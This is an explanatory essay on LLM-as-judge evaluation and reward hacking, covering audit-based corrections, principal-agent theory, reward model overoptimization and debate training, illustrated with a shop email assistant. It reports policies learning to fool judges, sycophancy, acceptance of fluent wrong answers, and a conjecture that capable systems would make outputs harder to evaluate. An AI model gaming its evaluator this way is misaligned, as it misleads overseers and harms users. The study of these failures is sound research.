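An overall agreement figure is especially misleading when the judge's job is to pick the best of several drafts (best-of-N selection). In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores across all the answers correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. Yet choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection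 would have achieved. GPT-5 picked the best answer 32 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge that detects only this difference will still correlate fairly well with human judgement overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was just 0.27. The shop's judge might similarly score replies about delivery dates high and replies about damaged goods low, and be right on average, but still be little help in choosing among four drafts to Ms Okafor.

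Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties nearly disappeared and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21 to 61 percent. Some of those pairs were easy because they contained a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, captured 69 percent of the possible improvement on a smaller sample, though all five judges in that test had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

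A test set can easily hide a judge's weakness at separating close candidates. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at this task. The reference scores are only proxies for quality, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Reinforcement learning also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, which suggests that the weakness matters in training too, but the study didn't test this.

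### Correcting the average with a human audit sample

If the owner only wants an average, such as the share of the 10,000 replies that people would pass, she can estimate it by combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 audited replies.

Write h for the human verdict on a reply and j for the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For every reply, h equals j plus the difference h − j, so the average of h equals the average of j plus the average difference. The owner knows the average of j over all the replies, and she can estimate the average difference from the audit:

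estimate = mean of j over all N replies + mean of (h − j) over the n audited replies

If she chose the audited replies at random, this estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. In the example, the mean difference is 3 − 15 = −12 points, so the corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 = 68 percent.

Dorner and colleagues give the variance of this estimate as

Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

when the audited replies are separate from the N others. Counting them among the N, as the owner does, makes only a tiny difference here. The first term is 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000, or 0.000016. For the second, h − j is 1 or −1 on 18 percent of replies and averages −0.12, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.1656. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000828. The square root of the sum is about 0.029, a standard error of 2.9 percentage points.

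With human labels alone, the variance would be 0.70 × 0.30 / n, so the same precision would take about 250 labels. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore saved about 50 human labels. The owner can get a slightly more precise estimate by averaging the corrected figure with the plain human pass rate of 70 percent. The best weights, roughly 64 percent on the corrected figure and 36 percent on the human pass rate, give an estimate of 68.7 percent, about as precise as 280 human labels.

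The labellers must not see the judge's scores, or the correction would probably shrink towards zero. The owner also needs a new sample when she updates the assistant, because a judge's bias can differ between the systems it scores.

### The factor-of-two limit

A better judge would save more human labels, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for judges that are no more accurate than the system they judge. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

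Suppose 95 percent of the assistant's replies are good and the judge is right 95 percent of the time. The judge then makes as many errors as there are bad replies, which are what the owner is trying to measure. A judge that passed every reply would be just as accurate without detecting any failures.

The proof depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human verdicts h and the judge's verdicts j, which is the share of the variation in h that j accounts for. With unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, so the theorem holds if ρ² can't exceed one half.

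1. Convert each of the judge's verdicts into an accurate probability p that people would pass the reply. The variance that remains in h is the average of p(1 − p).
2. If the judge then passes replies at random with probability p, it is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), because it can pass a bad reply or fail a good one. The remaining variance is therefore half the judge's error rate, or e/2.
3. If a share b of the replies is good, the total variance of h is b(1 − b). The judge leaves a share (e/2) / (b(1 − b)) of it unexplained.
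4. The judge is no more accurate than the system, so e is at least 1 − b. The unexplained share is then at least 1/(2b), and since b can't exceed 1, that is at least one half.

The theorem states its condition for the judge's raw verdicts, and a separate proof shows that the condition still holds after the conversion in step 1.

The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the system. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the system, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many errors could make each human label worth up to four labels. This can happen when a strong model grades a weaker one, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when enough data exists to train a specialised judge. Access to the payments system might give the shop's judge a similar advantage.

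A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a larger gain. The shop's judge is wrong on 18 percent of replies and the assistant fails on 30 percent, so the ceiling is about 3.3, but the actual gain is only 1.4. In experiments on models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues rarely found a gain above two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged.

### How many human ratings to buy

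The same reasoning can tell the owner how many labels she needs before she pays for any. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n\*, the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. A small pilot study provides an estimate of ρ². If the judge grades N cases, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings required:

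n = n\* × N(1 − ρ²) / (N − n\*ρ²)

For example, suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 cases, 65 human ratings are enough. Grading more cases helps less and less, because the number of human ratings, n, can't fall below n\*(1 − ρ²), where n\* is the number needed without a judge. Here that minimum is 60. The shop's judge has a ρ² of about 0.3, so matching the precision of 250 human labels takes about 177, and even unlimited judge verdicts would reduce that only to 176. Where the factor-of-two limit applies, ρ² is at most one half, so the owner can't save more than half her labels.

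A judge may be better at some kinds of case than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. When a judge's accuracy varies like this, it helps to collect more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one worked example, the judge grades 500 cases of each of two kinds, with ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The most efficient design uses 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second. The saving over sampling both kinds at the same rate is usually modest. It was at most about 13 percent in the cases Kim tried, and barely 2 percent when the judge was only moderately better at one kind.

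The weak point is the pilot, because if it overestimates ρ², the formula recommends too few human ratings and the final estimate is less precise than planned. The estimate is still unbiased, though, and the owner can see the lack of precision in the standard error and collect more ratings.

### Errors that the labellers share

All of these calculations treat the human verdict as correct. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 replies tell customers that a refund has gone out when it hasn't. Neither the judge nor the people who label the sample can see the payments system, so both pass these replies. The difference h − j is zero for each of them, so the audit doesn't correct for them. Extra labels from the same people would only make the owner more confident in a pass rate that is too high.

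Agreement between human labellers doesn't rule out a shared misunderstanding of the task. Ravideshik and Kejriwal checked their results against two annotators who agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.90), but the annotators were the two researchers themselves, who would probably share any misunderstanding. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers in Anthropic's early work might also have agreed with one another. Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowdworkers are biased evaluators too, and that their labels need correcting against better ones, just as a model's do.

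Better labels usually require more evidence or expertise, which makes them more expensive. To check the refunds, somebody has to look up the payments. If the owner did that for her 200 audited replies, she would expect to find about six with a false promise.

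## Why a scored system neglects what is not scored

An evaluator can grade correctly and still lead the scored system away from the principal's intent, because the system gets no reward for anything she values that the score leaves out. The shop's judge has no access to the payments system, so even if it scored tone and completeness perfectly, an assistant trained on those scores would get no reward for checking whether a refund had gone out before saying it had. Economists analyzed this problem in human workers decades ago.

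### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and good writing for the basic skills on the test. Earlier models of incentive pay usually gave the worker a single task, so they couldn't represent the opponents' worry. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the worker divide his effort among several tasks. In the main version of their model, more effort on one task makes effort on every other task harder for him, so a bonus for a task the employer can measure draws effort away from the ones she can't.

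The best bonus may be zero when important parts of a job are hard to measure. Suppose a homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. If the job is worthless without those things, she should pay a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time. This result holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, which Holmstrom and Milgrom support by assuming that people enjoy work up to a point. Similarly, a language model can write passable replies before anyone trains it on the shop's grades, so not training it on them is a real option.

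Everything depends on whether the tasks compete. When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, the formula for the best bonus has the numerator

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

and a denominator that shrinks the bonus to allow for noisy measurement. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is the amount by which doing more of one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be otherwise.

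Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, reported that recent empirical work had found workers shifting their effort in this way.

### Scores that reward useless work

A score can also reward things that the principal doesn't value. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract that rewards something other than the principal's true objective generally won't produce the best effort, even from a risk-neutral agent. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version of the argument.

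Suppose the shop pays a human clerk according to the judge's score. He puts effort a₁ into solving problems and a₂ into pleasantries. The owner values only a₁, but the score is a₁ + a₂. Each kind of effort costs the clerk half its square, so with a bonus of b per point he puts b into each. The value of his work minus the cost of his effort is then b − b², which peaks at 1/4 when b = 1/2. If the score counted only problem-solving, the maximum would be twice as high. At b = 1 the net value is zero, because the clerk's effort costs as much as the solved problems are worth, so weak incentives are better than strong ones when the score is distorted.

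Gibbons credits Baker with the further point that a measure can correlate well with true value and still be a bad thing to reward. A firm's earnings and share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect the long run. Similarly, if the shop's judge agrees with the owner mainly about which kinds of email get good replies, she learns little from that agreement about what training on the judge's scores would encourage.

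### The version for AI systems

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task model to AI. A task has N qualities, and the evaluator scores only K of them. The system divides a limited budget B of effort, such as computation, among the qualities. More effort always improves a quality, but with diminishing returns. The principal gives each quality a true weight w, and the evaluator gives each scored quality a reward weight r.

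The alignment gap, λ, is the degree to which the system's behaviour follows the score instead of the principal's own objective. It lies between 0 and 1. The system behaves as if it were maximising the weighted sum of the qualities, using these effective weights:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a scored quality
- (1 − λ)w for an unscored quality

Wang and Huang's main proposition is that every unscored quality gets less effort than the principal would want, and that she gets less total value than she could. They prove this for cases where both the ideal and the actual division of effort include some for every quality.

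1. The system does best by its effective weights when a little more effort would add the same weighted amount to every quality. Otherwise it could gain by moving effort from one to another.
2. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change this division, so only relative weights matter. An unscored quality's effective weight is 1 − λ times its true weight. For a scored quality the multiple is higher, because the reward adds to it.
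3. Suppose an unscored quality still got at least its ideal effort. Because returns diminish, more effort on it would add no more than in the ideal division. To keep the weighted gains equal, every scored quality would need more than its ideal effort, and every other unscored quality at least its ideal effort. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible.
4. The actual division therefore differs from the ideal one. Since only one division is ideal, the principal gets less value.

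For example, suppose the owner values completeness and accuracy equally, but the judge scores only completeness. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and that r and w are both 1. The effective weights are then 1 for completeness and 1 − λ for accuracy. Under these assumptions, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

At λ = 0.5 the weights are 1 and 0.5, so effort splits 80/20 between completeness and accuracy instead of 50/50. With a budget of 1, the total value is √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split. Accuracy falls by 37 percent, but completeness rises by 26 percent, so the total falls by only 5 percent. At λ = 0.9 effort splits about 99/1 and the total falls by 23 percent.

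### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index, D, as its effective weight divided by its true weight. In the example, D is 1 for completeness and 0.5 for accuracy when λ = 0.5. They suggest computing D before deployment to predict which qualities the system will neglect. A developer can find r by measuring how much the reward model's output changes when a quality changes, and can estimate w by asking experts or users. Their own example is sycophancy. If human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, a reward model trained on their choices will give too much weight to pleasing people.

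One of their corollaries is wrong as stated. Under it, a scored quality gets more than its ideal effort only when r is greater than w, which would make D greater than 1. But in the example, completeness has a D of exactly 1, and its share of the effort still rises from 50 to 80 percent. D is informative only when compared across qualities.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a distortion index based on this work, but its version measures how thoroughly a set of test cases covers each quality. It gives a score of 1 to any quality the tests omit, so it would flag honesty if the tests left it out, even if the reward model rewarded honesty strongly. Both versions need someone to list the qualities beforehand, so neither can flag a quality that nobody has thought of.

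Wang and Huang call this kind of neglect reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, also counts it as a form of reward hacking but distinguishes it from exploiting flaws in a learned reward or a test. The distinction is useful because neglect doesn't require the system to fool anyone. Even if the owner's judge never made a mistake about completeness, accuracy would still suffer.

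### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as a system gains tools. If the email assistant can look up stock, the evaluator should check that it does so correctly. If it can also book couriers, the evaluator should check that it looks up the stock before making a booking. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

N = T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If half of them do, 5 tools give 10 qualities, 20 tools give 115 and 100 tools give 2,575. Suppose the shop can afford two checks per tool. It can cover every quality with 5 tools, 35 percent of them with 20, and 8 percent with 100.

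The argument needs the evaluation budget to grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and every check to cost at least some minimum amount. Wang and Huang think both conditions are realistic, because adding a tool costs about the same each time, while testing it with all the existing tools costs more each time. That seems right if developers test pairs one by one. But a single check on whether Ms Okafor's door arrived by Friday tests the stock list and the courier booking together. It is also doubtful that α stays constant, because most new tools may have nothing to do with most old ones. If each tool interacts with only a few others, a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up.

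Wang and Huang's main proposition doesn't prove their further claim that the distortion must grow as coverage falls. Suppose the example has many equally valued qualities, still with r = w and λ = 0.5. The loss is about 6 percent when the evaluator scores 35 percent of them, but only 3 percent when it scores 8 percent, because a score that covers very little also diverts very little effort.

The claim does hold in this example if the total reward stays the same and is concentrated on fewer qualities. The loss then rises from about 17 to about 50 percent. A fixed total is probably closer to practice, because common training algorithms rescale the total score no matter how few qualities go into it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) describes one such algorithm.

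### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable under any alignment method and any kind of evaluator. Their claim follows from their assumptions, but several of those assumptions are more restrictive than they appear.

One assumption is that unscored qualities get no reward at all. An LLM judge that gives a whole reply an overall mark is probably responding, at least weakly, to most of what the owner cares about. Wang and Huang reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1. But distortion depends on how the score weights each quality, not on the number of scores. An overall score whose effective weights equaled the true weights would cause no distortion. No real judge is that good, but even a weak signal helps a lot. The table shows what happens in the two-quality example if accuracy gets half the reward it deserves.

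| Alignment gap | Accuracy unscored | Accuracy rewarded at half its true weight |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 80/20 split, 5% of value lost | 64/36 split, 1% lost |
| λ = 0.9 | 99/1 split, 23% lost | 77/23 split, 4% lost |

Giving a quality a small weight in the score doesn't guarantee that training will preserve it. Xia and colleagues found that conciseness, which had little weight in their rubrics, declined during training as the total score rose.

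Training can also change qualities that are not scored. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts or training to strengthen one trait at a time in three models, and measured the effect on the rest of a set of 24 traits. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait. Some changes were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. The traits were dispositions, such as spitefulness and risk affinity, rather than qualities of an answer. Still, the results suggest that an unscored quality can move either way for reasons unrelated to scarce effort, and that the owner would struggle to predict the direction. Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts of the side effects of fine-tuning correlated with the actual effects at only about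 0.35.

Another assumption is that qualities compete for effort. Suppose each unit of completeness also adds half a unit of accuracy, perhaps because the assistant has to look up more facts to answer every question. In the two-quality example, the loss then falls from 5 to 2 percent at λ = 0.5, and from 23 to 12 percent at λ = 0.9. If the same effort always produced both qualities equally, there would be no loss. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but say that some neglect remains as long as the links are imperfect.

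This neglect depends on the budget of effort being fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker can choose to work harder overall, so when one task makes another easier, a bonus for the first can increase his effort on both. A language model writing a short email may have more computation than it needs, so greeting Ms Okafor by name takes nothing away from the search for a spare door. The qualities compete more under a word limit, or when they conflict, as completeness and conciseness often do.

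Giving one quality more weight in a score can improve a second quality and worsen a third. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave more weight to pragmatic quality, which is roughly how easy a process model is to understand. Pragmatic quality rose by 0.023 and semantic quality by 0.022, but syntactic quality, or conformity to the rules of the notation, fell by 0.079.

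When qualities compete, dividing the work may help. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to a second worker, with weaker ones. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) prove that giving each copy of a model a different reward and combining their outputs can produce a mix of qualities that no single reward could. The shop could have one copy work out how to fix the wardrobe and another write the letter. It would be harder to assign persuasiveness and honesty to different copies, since both are properties of the same sentences.

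Wang and Huang also treat λ as given. That is reasonable in the economics of employment, because an employer usually has to accept a worker's goals and can only offer incentives. But Korinek and Balwit point out that the central question in AI alignment is how to give the agent its goals. λ then depends partly on training. Teaching a model to care about accuracy for its own sake would lower λ, and long training on an incomplete score might raise it.

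λ is also hard to measure. Wang and Huang propose comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a trained policy keeps its habits when the scoring stops. An assistant that had learned to ignore accuracy would ignore it in both conditions, and the comparison would suggest, wrongly, that the score had no hold on it.

Finally, the proposition's baseline is an ideal that nobody can reach. In this model, a system with λ = 0 does exactly what the principal wants without any scoring, so scoring can only make things worse. The shop owner wants to know whether training on the scores improves the assistant, and the proposition can't show that.

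### Changing the objective along the way

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to prevent this neglect by scoring everything, for much the same reasons that firms leave gaps in their contracts. Some requirements take too much work to specify, and nobody knows how to turn others into a reward. But a principal who can score only a few qualities at a time can change which ones she scores.

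Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model in which the system pursues only the stated objective. They count the system as successful if the principal ends up better off than at the start. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The stated objective includes only revenue and engagement.

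Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. When the objective reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and the total is 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

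Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, fully optimising an incomplete objective takes the principal's utility below any level she chooses. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Among all possible states at least as good as the chosen level, one scores highest on the stated objective. The system can score higher still by reducing an unmentioned attribute further and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one. The new state scores higher than every state that meets the chosen level, so it must fall below that level.

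The second condition explains why the completeness example is so much milder. Its loss can't exceed 29 percent, because accuracy can't fall below zero. An assistant that can issue refunds could cost the shop far more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes nobody has listed. The second is to update the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, those are whichever attributes are currently lowest, so the designer would begin with revenue and engagement and stop the system when all four attributes reached 5.

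The guarantee for this second remedy holds only near the current state, where a higher score on a well-chosen objective means a better outcome. Further away, a higher score may not mean a better outcome, so the system mustn't change things too quickly for the principal to react. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up unmentioned attributes only in exchange for gains on mentioned ones. Without that assumption, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the system off immediately.

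The shop owner applies this remedy informally when she reads a batch of replies and revises her rubric. If accuracy has slipped, she can add it to the rubric and perhaps drop the greeting, which the assistant now gets right. The speed limit means she should do this before training has gone far, rather than wait until the assistant's average score stops rising.

Updating works only if the system doesn't interfere with it. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable system would put some effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. A more ordinary obstacle is limited information. The principal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the full state of the world, including the attributes she left out of the objective, but the shop owner sees only a sample of replies. Unless she also looks up the payments, she may have no reason to add accuracy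 to the rubric.

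## What happens when a model is trained on an automated judge's scores

Neglect can happen even when a judge grades correctly. Real judges also make mistakes, such as overrating replies with a cheerful closing line, and training on their scores can make those mistakes more common. The distortion index doesn't measure these mistakes because it concerns only the weights in a score.

Judge exploitation is hard to study because researchers can detect it only by comparing the judge's scores with a better measure of quality, and human labels cost too much to collect throughout training. Some researchers use a stronger model's judgments in place of human labels. Others use problems with known answers, such as mathematics, and hide the answers from the judge.

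### The rise and fall of true quality

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked both that model's score and the large model's score.

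The researchers optimised against the reward model by best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, and by reinforcement learning. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had shifted the distribution of answers. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

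Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve to each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality. α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce them. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the highest-scoring of about 148 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers loses a quarter of that peak gain, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher. In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

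The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from that point, had the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

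Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then raises expected quality by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, expected quality still rises by half a point for each point of score.

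Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If developers have M comparisons and let the policy move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the expected gain is at most

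σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers and p is the share of them that suit a given prompt. The proof has two parts.

1. If the starting policy chooses without any knowledge of quality, a policy within K of it can gain at most σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. At best the policy picks the best of these, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

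The lower of the two limits applies. To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The gains from smaller reward models trained on these labels closely followed the predicted curve, with an R² of 97 to 99 percent.

Because of the logarithm, collecting more labels raises the ceiling only slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38 percent. The useful distance for the policy also grows only with the logarithm of M, and optimising beyond that distance adds risk without any gain the data can support.

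### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose before it fell, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found almost no rise. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A fixed LLM judge read each problem and solution and marked the final answer as correct or incorrect, without seeing the right answer. Wang used eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in twelve pairings with the two models.

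The table shows four of the smaller policy's pairings, before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems that Wang kept out of training.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

No pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Most of the errors the judges accepted were ordinary ones in fluent solutions. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 7B judge accepted a solution that worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

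Accuracy rose during training in eleven of the twelve pairings. But models answer with some randomness during training, and in the four pairings that Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its sampled answers had moved closer to the ones it already gave the highest probability, and those were hardly more accurate than before.

Wang also repeated the training with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were probably responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much from a perfect judge either. The losses in the table can still be attributed to the judges, because the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at about a third with correct rewards.

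Judges that were more accurate before training tended to come to accept fewer additional wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured accuracy as how often a judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one, which ranged from 68 to 89 percent. Size was a less reliable guide. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters came to accept 37 percent of the additional wrong answers it could have, while the OLMo judge of the same size came to accept 85 percent.

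The 3B Qwen judge had a bigger capability lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet it failed 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the theory that a judge is safe as long as it is sufficiently more capable than the policy. However, twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's own accuracy from the effect of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the policy. The judges also had to answer yes or no without any reasoning.

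### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to reproduce its scores, some directly and some after reasoning. They then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the gold judge grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

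Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither adding a KL penalty nor giving the judge rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

When policies were trained on the main reasoning judges' scores, the gold judge's scores kept rising, sharply so after 700 to 1,000 steps. Most experiments would have ended there and reported success, but the researchers also read the outputs of one policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to produce outputs that persuade judges without serving the user, and it did this throughout the roughly 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

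The problem also appeared on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. The same policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. The other two policies didn't do as well, so the effect depends on the model as well as the judge.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 and a 4B judge that did scored 85.9. Yet training on the 14B judge's scores led to a clear fall in the gold score, while training on the 4B judge's scores led to very high gold scores. Giving the 14B judge the gold judge's rubrics raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the fall. Agreement is measured on existing outputs, and training produces different ones.

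Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and others only to match its scores. The two versions of the 4B judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1), but only training against the first led to high gold scores. Perhaps a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its errors, so that training against the copy produces outputs that both judges score too highly. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the gold judge is least likely to detect exploitation of the judge that imitates it best.

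This affects how to interpret every experiment that uses a model as the gold judge, including Gao and colleagues'. If the gold score falls while the training score rises, something has almost certainly gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved or may have learned to fool both judges. The researchers found out which only by reading the outputs.

### Adding a critic

Debate training is another way to help a judge. A critic attacks each answer before the judge decides, and the critic is rewarded for winning. The hope is that a true position is easier to defend than a false one. Earlier tests with human judges had given mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training models to win debates could make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

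In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether debate also protects a judge during long training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
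3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solution earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critique earns the rest.

After training, only the ability to write solutions matters. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | falls |
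| Judge after a critique | 74.7% | holds |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | levels off |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers. That is a modest gain of two percentage points, and the last column matters more. A principal with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so she can't tell when to stop training. With debate, she loses much less accuracy if she stops late.

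The judge's performance explains part of the difference. Without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The correlation stayed stable for much longer when the judge had a critic.

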